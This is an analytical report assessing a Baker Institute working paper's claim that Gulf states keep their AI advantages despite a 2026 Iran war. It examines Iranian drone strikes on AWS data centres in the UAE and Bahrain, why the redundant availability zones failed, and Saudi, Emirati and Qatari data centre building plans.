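# The Baker Institute's argument that Gulf states keep their advantages in AI despite the Iran war

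## The paper, its author and its claim

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is a bloc of six Arab monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain. Oil and gas exports built their economies, and migrants hold most private-sector jobs. In recent years some of these states have also invested heavily in artificial intelligence (AI), buying stakes in foreign AI companies and planning data centres at home. In April 2026, six weeks into a war in which Iran had attacked all six states, Rice University's Baker Institute, a policy research centre in Houston, published a working paper by the economist Justin Alexander. In *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, Alexander (2026) argued that the Gulf states can still become a major centre of AI.

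Much of the argument concerns data centres. An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of specialised chips, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep the chips running. Training, the computation that creates an AI model, can happen far from any user. Distance can matter for inference, the computation that answers users once the model exists, because a long cable route adds delay, which is a problem for live translation or for guiding a vehicle. A data centre's size, or capacity, is usually measured by the electrical power it can use, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The companies that run cloud computing on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

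### The war from February to December 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and, within hours, at all six Gulf states. Its targets in the Gulf included military bases, airports, energy plants and data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Iran also largely shut the Strait of Hormuz, which carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas in peacetime.

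The dates below up to August come from Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), except the ceasefire extension, which comes from ABC News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026). Later entries come from the *Iran–Gulf weekly brief* (2026) by Vigil Consilium, a small monitoring site.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran; Iran retaliates across the region |
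| 8 April | Iran and the United States agree a two-week ceasefire, which President Trump later extends indefinitely |
| 12 April | Trump announces a naval blockade after talks in Pakistan fail |
| 11 June | Iran announces the full closure of the strait and attacks US military targets in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan |
| 18 June | The two sides sign a memorandum that opens 60 days of talks |
| 8 July | US forces strike 80 Iranian targets, Iran attacks 85 US military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, and Trump says the ceasefire "is over" |
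| 17 August | The 60 days run out without a final agreement; new US sanctions follow |
| 10–11 October | Attacks on Saudi airports kill at least 13 people as fighting grows between Saudi Arabia and the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen |
| 2–5 December | Three tankers come under attack, one in the strait and two off the UAE's east coast |

The June memorandum broke down over control of the strait. Krauss (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The US and Iran have blown past red lines*, that the text called for a full reopening but also suggested that Iran would manage traffic and perhaps charge fees later. Iran read this as a right of control and warned ships not to use an alternative route overseen by the US military. On 25 June, a week after the signing, an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship. US strikes and Iranian counter-strikes followed and had wrecked the deal by mid-July. Later that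 month, Iran stopped its attacks on US allies after two nights without American strikes, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026), but the lull did not lead to a settlement.

In early December Iran and the United States were still at war but trading strikes less often, according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026), and Qatari and Emirati officials had just met the US vice president to try to revive negotiations. In *Middle East conflict*, Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues (2026) reported for Gulf News that Trump had ruled out any further deal with Iran. Debris from a Houthi missile wounded four people in Riyadh the same week.

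### Author, status and date

Alexander is the director of Khalij Economics, a consultancy on Gulf economies, and a non-resident fellow at the Baker Institute. According to his biography at the Arab Gulf States Institute, he lived in Qatar for seven years, mostly as an economic adviser at the finance ministry, and now mainly advises investors and governments on the Gulf. He says in the paper that a Gulf government approached him in late 2025 about an AI course for cabinet ministers. He therefore knows the region's public finances better than most people who write about AI there, and some of his clients probably have a stake in its success. Some of the paper's evidence is his own work. Khalij Economics compiled the tables of Gulf investments, and he made the rough budget forecasts for 2026 in March.

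A working paper is research that an institution circulates before or instead of formally publishing it. According to the notice at the front, this one "has not been through editorial review", and outside experts reviewed the material "wherever feasible", which leaves open how much of it they saw. The notice also attributes the views to the author alone, so "the Baker Institute's argument" is shorthand for Alexander's.

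Alexander finished the first version of the paper in late February 2026, just before the war, and describes it as "broadly optimistic". It has seven chapters on the Gulf's strengths and one on what AI could do for the region's own economies. After the war began, he added a section on its implications and revised some other passages, such as those on oil revenue. The file is dated 10 April 2026, two days after the ceasefire, but the war section does not mention a ceasefire, and its latest evidence comes from March. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, reported on the paper in May.

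### What the paper claims

Alexander concludes that, "despite the short-term uncertainties", the Gulf is still "well-positioned to become a major hub in a multipolar AI landscape", meaning one with several centres. He does not predict that it will overtake the United States or China, whose leading companies he calls "well ahead in many ways". In his title, too, he claims only that the Gulf is keeping its "Advantages", which is more modest than claiming that it leads in AI.

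"The Gulf" also needs some narrowing, because the six states have no common AI programme and may end up competing with one another. Most of the activity that Alexander describes is in Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and he says that none of the others yet has an effort as substantial. If only Abu Dhabi succeeded, the claim could look true even though we would have learned little about Oman or Kuwait.

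The claim is hard to test because "well-positioned" describes a starting point. A country can be well placed and still fail, so a single cancelled or completed project would not settle the question. Alexander also does not say how big a major hub is, though his figures allow a rough scale. He cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States had about 15 GW of AI computing capacity at the start of 2026, three quarters of the world's total, and would reach 50 GW by 2028. The largest Gulf project, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, is to have 5 GW. If it were complete today, it would equal a third of the American total, but only a tenth of the 2028 forecast. Alexander warns that definitions of capacity vary, but the comparison shows that timing matters as much as size. The paper gives few near-term dates. One is 2026, when the first 200 MW is due at Stargate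 UAE, the part of the Abu Dhabi campus in which OpenAI is a partner. Comparing the Gulf's working capacity, delivered chips and paying foreign customers with what rival countries add over the same period would be a fairer test than counting announcements.

### The premises and how to test them

Alexander's argument depends on four claims, though he does not number them. The first is that the growth of AI depends on scarce inputs, and the second is that the Gulf has those inputs or can get them. The third is that Gulf economies stand to gain an unusual amount from AI, which gives their rulers a reason to persist. The fourth is that the harm from the war is limited and mostly temporary.

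Alexander supports his argument about scarcity with a McKinsey projection that AI could require $5.2 trillion of capital spending by 2030, and an International Energy Agency scenario in which data centres' share of the world's electricity use rises from 1.5% in 2024 to 3% in 2030. Long waits for power, chips and credit would support his argument. A glut would weaken it, whether caused by a collapse in AI investment or by chips and software so efficient that demand for power levelled off. He expects efficiency to increase demand instead, citing the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that better steam engines increased the use of coal because they made steam power worth using in more places. That is plausible for AI, though it holds only as long as cheaper computing keeps attracting enough new use.

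Scarcity does not always help the Gulf. In *If Compute is the New Oil*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the war, Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin pointed out that computing power, unlike oil, cannot be captured by one country at a single point, because it depends on several chokepoints at once, including chips, software, energy and data centres. The Gulf has energy and money but needs American permission to import the best chips, so it benefits from a power shortage in Virginia but suffers from a chip shortage.

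Alexander lists seven "enablers," his term for the inputs and the conditions for using them. The table gives his case for each one and what he wrote about the war's effect on it.

| Enabler | Case before the war | Effect of the war, as of spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Centralised monarchies decide and build fast | None, or a stronger commitment |
| Surplus capital | State-owned investment funds manage over $5 trillion | Budget deficits likely in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar; the funds can go on investing |
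| Cheap, abundant energy | Low-cost gas and solar power, and quick construction of new plants | Damage to a fifth of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas; no assessment of electricity supply |
| Human capital | Openness to skilled migrants, and training for citizens | A slump in technology job listings and applications; some migrants leaving, numbers unknown |
| Geography | A place on the cable routes between Europe, Asia and Africa | Delays to new cables; sites far from Iran become more attractive |
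| Business environment | Low taxes, foreign ownership, easier sharing of data | Damage to the perceived stability on which it rested |
| International relationships | Working ties with both Washington and Beijing | Frustration with the United States, but no sharp break |

Leadership commitment is the only enabler that Alexander describes as unaffected. In his conclusion he calls energy "abundant and reliable", although he reports strikes on energy infrastructure in the section on the war and does not consider how they affected reliability. He also leaves talent out of his closing list of strengths without giving a reason. This may be an oversight, but talent is among the enablers for which he reports the clearest early damage.

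Other analysts had come to a similar list before the war. Yacoubian and Zabin named cheap energy, capital, light regulation and a central location. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, ranked capital first and estimated that the ruling families of the three leading states control about $3.5 trillion of sovereign wealth. These enablers do not necessarily produce a hub. Kuwait has resources similar to its neighbours' but lagged far behind them, which Alexander attributes to a lack of focus at the top; he writes that without leadership the other enablers would not have been enough. If one missing condition can cancel the rest, counting advantages is a poor guide to whether a state will become a hub. Physical security may be another such condition. Alexander treats stability as part of the business environment, yet migrants, cable owners and lenders all depend on it. The premise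 would be supported if Gulf projects came into service sooner and at lower cost than comparable ones elsewhere, with the extra spending on insurance and defence included, and weakened if projects stalled even though money and power were available.

Alexander also argues that the Gulf itself stands to benefit from AI. He says its citizens have less to fear from automation than people elsewhere, because migrants would bear many of the job losses and the richer states could compensate their nationals. He adds that AI can raise productivity in government and the oil industry, and that data centres everywhere increase demand for the energy the Gulf sells. His productivity figures come largely from the companies themselves, so independently measured gains would support him better. His case would be weaker if many citizens lost clerical government jobs, a danger he acknowledges. Even if he is right,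 these benefits explain why Gulf governments want AI but only partly why the world's data centres should be in the Gulf, because a ministry in Riyadh can use AI that runs on computers in Europe.

The premise about the war is the easiest to check, since Alexander stated what would count against it. He argued that confidence among investors and migrants would depend above all on how the war ended. If it ended with a credible agreement, or with a broad acceptance that it had cost too much to repeat, confidence "could return quickly". The worst outcomes would be serious instability inside Iran, or an expectation that the United States or Israel would periodically bomb it again. For a few weeks in June, the better outcome seemed to have arrived. Even then, Nakhoul (2026), in *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war*, reported for Reuters that the fighting had left Gulf confidence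 in American protection "deeply shaken". The renewed strikes of June and July came close to the pattern Alexander had feared, and none of his scenarios covers a war that is still unfinished after nine months. By his own test, his description of the war's effects as "short-term uncertainties" has held up poorly.

The harm is not necessarily permanent, and the Gulf has not necessarily lost its place. The harshest view, common in Washington after the first strikes on data centres, was that the region is too unstable for critical infrastructure and that AI work should move elsewhere. The Middle East Institute's *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* disputes this, though it flatly rejects only the narrower claim that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. AGSI's analysis of the war's effects took a middle position, that the conflict does not erase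 the logic of Gulf AI "completely" but obliges governments to provide protection as well as money and political will. How hyperscalers act while the threat persists would settle the matter. If they repair their sites and go on building, the Gulf can absorb the damage. If they formally keep their contracts but send new work to other regions, the war has taken away an advantage that the Baker Institute paper counts as retained.

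## Iranian strikes on cloud data centres

The data centres that Iran damaged belonged to AWS, so Amazon's experience is the best evidence so far of how a hyperscaler fares in the Gulf during attacks. AWS groups its data centres into geographic regions and divides each region into availability zones of one or more data centres, so that the other zones can keep running if one fails. It opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

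### The attacks, March to July 2026

The first hit came on 1 March, the second day of the war. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time, objects struck a data centre in zone 2, one of AWS's three UAE zones, "creating sparks and fire", according to an AWS customer notice copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). Zone 3 also failed at about ten the next morning, and problems began in Bahrain within minutes of that. The first Bahrain notice logged in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) came three minutes before AWS first reported new errors in the UAE.

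AWS at first described the failures in zone 3 and in Bahrain only as "localized" power issues. That night it blamed drones for all of the damage. It said that "two of our facilities were directly struck" in the UAE, and that a drone had hit close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged its infrastructure.

Accounts differ on how many sites were hit directly. Alexander writes that a Shahed-136 drone hit one AWS site in Dubai, and that nearby strikes disrupted a second site there and one in Bahrain. Yasir Atalan, in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, written for the Arab Gulf States Institute, counts two direct hits in the UAE, which matches AWS's notice. Alexander's version resembles what AWS had published by the morning of 2 March, before it attributed the failure of zone 3 to a drone.

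By 12 March Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, had published a list of about 30 further targets, which it called "enemy technology infrastructure". Desmarais (2026), in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*, reported for Euronews that the sites belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. They included data centres, offices and an Nvidia engineering centre, and several were in Dubai and Tel Aviv. Tasnim had picked most of them because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services in the region.

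Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again on 24 March, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* noted that AWS's public dashboard showed no new incident. That is weak evidence either way, because AWS had announced on 3 March that it would send further updates directly to affected customers. Amazon confirmed that the conflict had disrupted the region but described no damage.

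IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists 18 companies that the Revolutionary Guards threatened on 31 March, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and G42, the Abu Dhabi company that leads the planned 5 GW campus. The Guards said they would hit one of the companies' facilities "for every assassination in Iran", starting at 8 pm Tehran time the next day. They told employees to stay away from work and people living within a kilometre of the facilities to leave.

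The next reported strike hit Amazon, which was not among the 18. On 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were putting out a fire at an unnamed company's premises after an Iranian attack. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon's cloud operation had been damaged (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). The Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" the centre. They also said Amazon was preparing to leave the region, but gave no evidence, as Ynet News noted in *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

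The incident at Oracle was much smaller. On 4 April debris from an interception hit the façade of the building that houses Oracle's offices in Dubai Internet City, causing slight damage and no injuries. Dubai's media office had dismissed reports of an Iranian attack on the city as "fake news", according to Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026). Oracle was on the list of 18, but we can infer little from falling debris about what Iran was aiming at, and nothing about how well a data centre withstands a hit.

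In July, after strikes resumed, the Guards claimed twice in one week to have hit Amazon's Bahrain centre, NDTV reported. it-daily's *Renewed Attack* reported one claim that several cruise missiles had destroyed it. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain confirmed this at the time, and when AWS later explained the loss of the region, it mentioned only the damage from March and April. The region had already been out of service for about three months by July, so another hit would have made little difference to customers.

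### Iran's reasons

Iran gave two justifications. According to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Iran's Fars news agency wrote after the March strikes that the attack on the Bahrain facility was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. By the end of the month the Revolutionary Guards were calling American technology companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets" and threatening reprisals. The change matters to data centre operators in the Gulf because a building that serves only banks should be fairly safe if Iran chooses targets for what they do, but not if it is punishing companies.

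The military claim is partly true. The US armed forces run some of their work on AWS, and Kahn reports that this includes intelligence functions that use Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic. Several news organisations also reported that the military used Claude to identify targets during the strikes on Iran. This does not show that such work ran in Bahrain or the UAE, since a cloud provider can run it on another continent. AWS declined to comment, and it is not known whether the attacks interrupted any military computing.

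Alexander sees the war's most direct effect as the realisation that data centres are easy to damage and can count as "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Russia and Ukraine had already attacked each other's data centres, but he calls the Dubai strike the first military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, reached the same view, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Alexander adds that the lesson applies to data centres everywhere. They are all vulnerable, but the threat is greater in Bahrain than in Virginia, which is out of reach of drones launched from Iran.

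### How a strike stops a cloud service

A drone can stop a data centre without destroying many of its computers. According to the notices about zone 2 in the UAE, the impact damaged the building and started a fire. The fire department then cut the power, including the backup generators, which would have kept the servers running through an ordinary blackout. Five hours later, AWS was still waiting for permission to switch the power back on. AWS later said that firefighting had also caused water damage at some of the sites.

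Cooling is another weak point. Servers overheat and must shut down without it, and the chillers usually stand in the open, like the generators. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, said that knocking out some of the chillers can be enough to take a site fully offline. Alexander also counts the site's external power lines and data cables as weak points. Most data centres have fences, guards and cameras to keep out intruders, but these offer no protection against an attack from the air.

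The near miss in Bahrain in March caused enough damage to shut down a zone. AWS said it had to repair the building, the cooling and the power systems, coordinate with the local authorities and check that its staff could work safely. In the UAE it also had to examine the stored data and repair the storage where necessary. Several of these steps depend on people outside the company, which is one reason its early forecasts were too optimistic.

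### Why the other zones did not take over

AWS designed its availability zones to withstand accidents, such as a fire in one building or a local power cut. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that each region has at least three zones, which are separate but within 100 km of one another. The protection depends on the zones failing independently. If each of three zones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being down on any given day, and the failures are unrelated, two or more will be down together on about three days in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy deliberately attacks the company's sites, because the failures are then no longer independent. Drones that can cross the Gulf can also reach zones 100 km apart.

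The multi-zone design worked for most of the first day. AWS said on 1 March that customers who had spread their applications across several zones were not affected by the loss of zone 2. Its file-storage service, S3, can survive the complete loss of one zone, and it kept running normally. Then zone 3 failed while zone 2 was still down, and many attempts to save or fetch data on S3 began to fail.

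The two zones were lost about seventeen hours apart, although *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), written for the research company TeleGeography, describes the losses as simultaneous. The gap is worse for cloud providers than a simultaneous hit, because it means an attacker does not need to strike both zones at once. The second strike only has to come before the company has repaired the damage from the first, and here the repairs took months.

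The failure spread because many AWS services depend on others. Severe problems with S3 and the database service DynamoDB took down or degraded Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand; RDS, which manages conventional databases; and Kinesis and CloudWatch, which handle data streams and monitoring. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, kept existing servers running in zone 1 but could not start new ones anywhere in the region. Customers therefore could not move their work into zone 1, even though it was still running. The web console and command-line tools they would have used for the move were also failing.

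In Bahrain, the loss of even a single zone caused wider problems. On 2 March the software company Kong tried to move its Middle East service to the other Bahrain zones, but "critical AWS services" there were not responding, it told customers in *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). AWS repaired some of the damage with software. By 3 March customers in the UAE could save and retrieve new files, but full access to older files had to wait until the buildings were repaired.

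Christian lists some of the businesses that reported outages, including three of the UAE's largest banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank), the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app with millions of users. Customers with a copy of their data in another region could restart from there, and AWS urged everyone to do so. But some banks, hospitals and government agencies must by law keep their data inside the country, so they could not move to a region abroad and had to wait. Christian thinks governments may eventually have to permit foreign backups, which would protect the data but weaken one of the reasons for keeping computers in the Gulf.

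### What AWS could not restore

Over two months, AWS's estimates of the repair time rose from hours to months. The dates in the table are in Universal Time.

| Notice (2026) | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Zone 2 down; recovery "multiple hours away" | No incident yet |
| 2 March | Zones 2 and 3 down; at least a day | One zone down; at least a day |
| 3 March | Recovery expected to be "prolonged" | Recovery expected to be "prolonged" |
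| 30 April | Unreliable; several months | Unavailable; several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in zone 2 beyond recovery; work continues on zones 1 and 3 | Data held only in this region beyond recovery; next update in early 2027 |

Markovic (2026) reported AWS's September statements for Help Net Security in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, and Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces them. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers had left between the failure of the first zone in March and the failure of a second in April, which took down the whole region. AWS helped those who remained to start again elsewhere, from backups where they had any. Data with no copy outside Bahrain were lost. After the notice of 30 April,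 the database company MongoDB had already warned its own users, in *Impaired Cluster Operations*, that it could not recover data stored only there.

In the UAE, the permanent loss is in zone 2, where the fire was. Zone 1 was working normally in early March, but by September AWS counted it among the affected zones, without saying what had gone wrong. In November, the outage monitor Sentivel still listed both regions as down.

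Alexander wrote of "short-term uncertainties" in April and could not have known what AWS would say in September, but he could have included the strike of 1 April, which his account omits. The phrase is wrong for AWS's customers in Bahrain, because an end to the war would not restore their data and AWS's Bahrain region will have been out of action for about nine months when the company next reports on it.

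The phrase is easier to defend for the Gulf as a whole. TeleGeography counts 18 cloud regions opened across the Middle East since 2018, and the confirmed outages affect two of them. Alexander also notes that the Gulf's existing data centres were mostly for ordinary cloud computing, so the strikes did not destroy the large AI sites on which his argument rests, many of which are not yet built. AWS has not pulled out. It says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE. Its commitment to customers in Bahrain "in the long term" is vaguer and does not mention rebuilding.

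### Whether Iran achieved its aim

Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, argued in May that Iran had attacked the data centres to make investors question whether the Gulf was stable enough to invest in, and that "it did not work" (*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, 2026). He bases this on three of the advantages that Alexander lists (capital, energy and geography), which he thinks the war has not changed. The capital, in his view, comes from states that plan over generations and will not be deterred by one drone. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the east coast of the United States.

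Atalan, who works at CSIS, had been more pessimistic in Foreign Policy a month earlier. In *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026), he wrote that the war had "ended the illusion" that Gulf data centres were "insulated commercial assets". He expected the Gulf to keep pursuing AI because it still had the capital, energy and political will, an argument close to Soliman's. But he expected future deals to come with security guarantees, defence cooperation and stricter political conditions. In his analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, he forecast "delay and diversification rather than abandonment" and reported that Indian data centre companies had received enquiries for up to 500 MW of capacity within a couple of weeks.

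The two men therefore agree on more than their headlines suggest. They differ on whether the Gulf's old advantages are enough if its data centres are no longer safe. The September statements support Atalan, because they show that the data centres were not insulated from war. Customers lost data to a drone attack, and AWS had spent six months telling customers to move their work elsewhere. His forecast of delay fits the UAE, where AWS is rebuilding but has given no completion date. His proposal that Gulf states back up one another's data centres looks weaker, because Bahrain and the UAE lost zones within minutes of each other and Iran has attacked all six states. The backup sites he also suggests in India, Europe and the United States would be a better safeguard.

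Soliman's argument survives because it is mainly about governments, and a notice from Amazon is little evidence of what Abu Dhabi will spend. Some of his evidence is less convincing. He points out that Ukraine, South Korea and Taiwan all built up strategic industries under threat, but those industries were largely domestic and had nowhere else to go. Amazon can build elsewhere, and a few weeks before the September statements it announced another $6 billion data centre campus in Louisiana, as Haranas reported. The comparison of signal times also overstates the Gulf's advantage, since AWS has a region in Mumbai and need not serve Indian users from Virginia.

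By Soliman's figures, Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles by 6 May, and 253 of the drones and 150 of the missiles got through. He concludes from this interception rate of about 95% that defending data centres is "eminently feasible". A rate that may be good for a city can still leave a data centre exposed, because one hit or near miss can shut it down. If each drone has an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 drones aimed at the same site have an even chance of landing at least one hit. Real odds vary with the place and the defences, but Iran launched enough drones for several hundred such attempts. Soliman himself calls for air defence built around the data centres, which would change the odds but would have to be paid for.

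Whether Iran failed also depends on what it wanted. Soliman infers that it was trying to scare off investors, but Iran's published reasons were about military computing and assassinations. If it wanted to disable American-owned infrastructure, it succeeded in Bahrain and largely succeeded in the UAE. Whether the strikes will scare off investors is not yet known. Soliman concedes that some American hyperscalers, which answer to shareholders, were waiting to see how the war would end. His industry contacts expected projects to pick up quickly once the outlook was clearer. The outlook was still unclear in early December, and AWS had not said when either region would reopen.

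## State-led building plans and how the war changed them

Gulf rulers who want AI capacity at home have to build it there, while Amazon can put its next data centre on another continent. State-backed companies are behind most of the region's planned AI data centres, and they kept building through the war. But they also need American chips and want foreign customers, so their plans are vulnerable to cautious companies going elsewhere as well as to Iranian missiles.

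### From a ruler's decision to a building site

Alexander counts leadership and the business environment as two enablers, but in practice they work as one process. A ruler or a close relative decides that the country needs AI, and a sovereign wealth fund funds a company to carry out the decision. The state largely controls land and electricity and issues the permits, so the company can get a site and power without the local disputes that delay data centres in the United States. Foreign partners then join, paying low taxes and often owning what they build.

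He attributes the speed of this process to oil. Because oil revenue is volatile and will eventually run out, Gulf governments have learned to change course at short notice and to plan for lower revenue. They included AI in those plans early. In 2017 the UAE launched an AI strategy and appointed the world's first AI minister, which some people mocked as premature. Saudi Arabia created a data and AI authority two years later.

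Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, formed G42 in 2018. The company developed language models and applications and invested in data centres. When AI began to need more capital than a private company could raise, G42 joined with Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, to form the investment company MGX, which aims for a portfolio of $100 billion. G42 and MGX own Khazna, the developer that runs most of the UAE's data centres and is building the 5 GW campus. The ruling family therefore controls the companies that fund and build the campus, as well as the decisions about it.

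Saudi Arabia and Qatar later copied this approach. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the main Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025. HUMAIN took over an Arabic language model from the data authority and merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the national oil company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund launched Qai in December 2025, less than three months before the war.

For most of the twentieth century, foreign companies could hold only minority stakes in Gulf businesses. Dubai began to change this in the 1980s with free zones, and full foreign ownership is now possible in many sectors across the region. The change matters for the Abu Dhabi campus, which Alexander describes as a series of separately owned and operated data centres.

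He also cites the 2025 World Competitiveness Ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, which placed the UAE 5th among 69 economies, Qatar 9th, Saudi Arabia 17th, Bahrain 22nd, Oman 28th and Kuwait 36th. Those are good results, but they concern business in general, and the order is a poor guide to AI, since Saudi Arabia ranks below Qatar but has much larger AI plans. The ranking also dates from before the war, when foreign investors could still take the region's safety for granted.

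He also makes the narrower argument that Gulf governments can more easily pool their data and perhaps share it with companies, while in the United States, data useful for AI is scattered among many organisations and subject to strict privacy laws. Abu Dhabi's TAMM app, for example, brings together nearly a thousand government services. Pooled data helps a company that writes software for Gulf ministries, but it has little bearing on where OpenAI or Microsoft should put servers for customers in other countries.

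Alexander admits that the system depends on the judgement of a few officials and royals, who sometimes fund unproductive projects or suddenly reverse a policy. He thinks centralisation has nonetheless helped with AI, because governments that saw its potential could act on it sooner than most. That is fair for the period when acting early mattered most. Building several gigawatts of capacity is a different task, and if people outside the ruling circle cannot delay projects, they also cannot stop a bad one.

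Centralisation also helps little when leaders are not interested in AI, which is how Alexander explains Kuwait's slow start. Kuwait had no national AI strategy until 2024, seven years after the UAE. He may be right, but he judges leaders' interest largely by what their countries did, so the argument is partly circular.

### The plans of 2025

The region had about 1 GW of data centre capacity installed or under construction at the end of 2024, according to a Gulf Data Center Association count that Alexander cites. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40% of it and Qatar 10%. The table compares those shares with the plans the three states announced in 2025.

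| Country | Installed or under construction, end of 2024 | Plan announced in 2025 | Plan compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About 0.4 GW | 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | Over 12 times |
| Saudi Arabia | About 0.4 GW | 6.6 GW within a decade | Over 16 times |
| Qatar | About 0.1 GW | $20 billion venture, perhaps 1–2 GW | 10 to 20 times |

The capacity given for Qatar is Alexander's estimate from the money involved. He writes that the $20 billion from Qai and its partner, an AI infrastructure fund run by the Canadian investment company Brookfield, implies "several GW". That looks too high by his own figures, because he puts the cost of 1 GW at $10–20 billion or more, so the money would buy one or two. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is costing $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), and at that price Qatar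 would get two thirds of a gigawatt. It could reach several only if its tenants paid for their own chips, which are a large part of the cost.

A year and a half after the largest announcements, little of this had been built. In October 2026 the business publication MEED wrote that the region had the land, power and capital that developers need, but its pipeline was "still almost entirely at the design stage" (MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026)). The main exception is in Abu Dhabi.

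### The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the first phase, later known as Stargate UAE, as a 1 GW data centre. Its first 200 MW were due in 2026.

Work continued during the war, with extra protection for the builders when the fighting was at its worst, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, an early September Bloomberg report by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. Khazna told Bloomberg that it would deliver the 200 MW in the fourth quarter. In December it announced that it had finished the two buildings that will hold this capacity and that crews were preparing for the next phase (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Commissioning, in which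 engineers test the power, cooling and computers before customers can use them, was only starting. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* had said that the first phase should be operating before the end of the year, but by December very little time was left for commissioning.

The two buildings' 200 MW is 4% of the planned 5 GW and a fifth of the first gigawatt. A photo caption in *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) calls the first phase "now complete", which is true only if that phase means these two buildings and not the 1 GW that the two presidents unveiled. Still, 200 MW is about half of the capacity the country had installed or under construction two years earlier. Nagraj also reports that Khazna is about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai.

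The two buildings were finished about 19 months after the unveiling. At that pace, the full 5 GW would take 40 years. The pace should rise, because the first buildings on an empty site must wait for roads, substations and cables that later ones can share. How quickly Khazna adds the next 800 MW will be a better test of the state-led model. When Alexander wrote, nobody had given a date for the remaining 4 GW.

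### HUMAIN's progress in Saudi Arabia

HUMAIN has the largest targets in the Gulf but has achieved much less. It plans 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, and it says the war has not delayed it, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Saudi Arabia's national target is 3 GW by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026).

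Hancock and Al-Kinani both report that Saudi Arabia's capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW, but Hancock dates the higher figure to the first quarter of 2026 and Al-Kinani to early 2023. The later date fits better with the Gulf Data Center Association's count of only about 400 MW at the end of 2024, which included sites under construction. If the later date is right, Saudi Arabia has been adding roughly 90 MW a year. It would need to add more than 500 MW a year to reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, and nearly 1 GW a year after that to meet the 2034 target.

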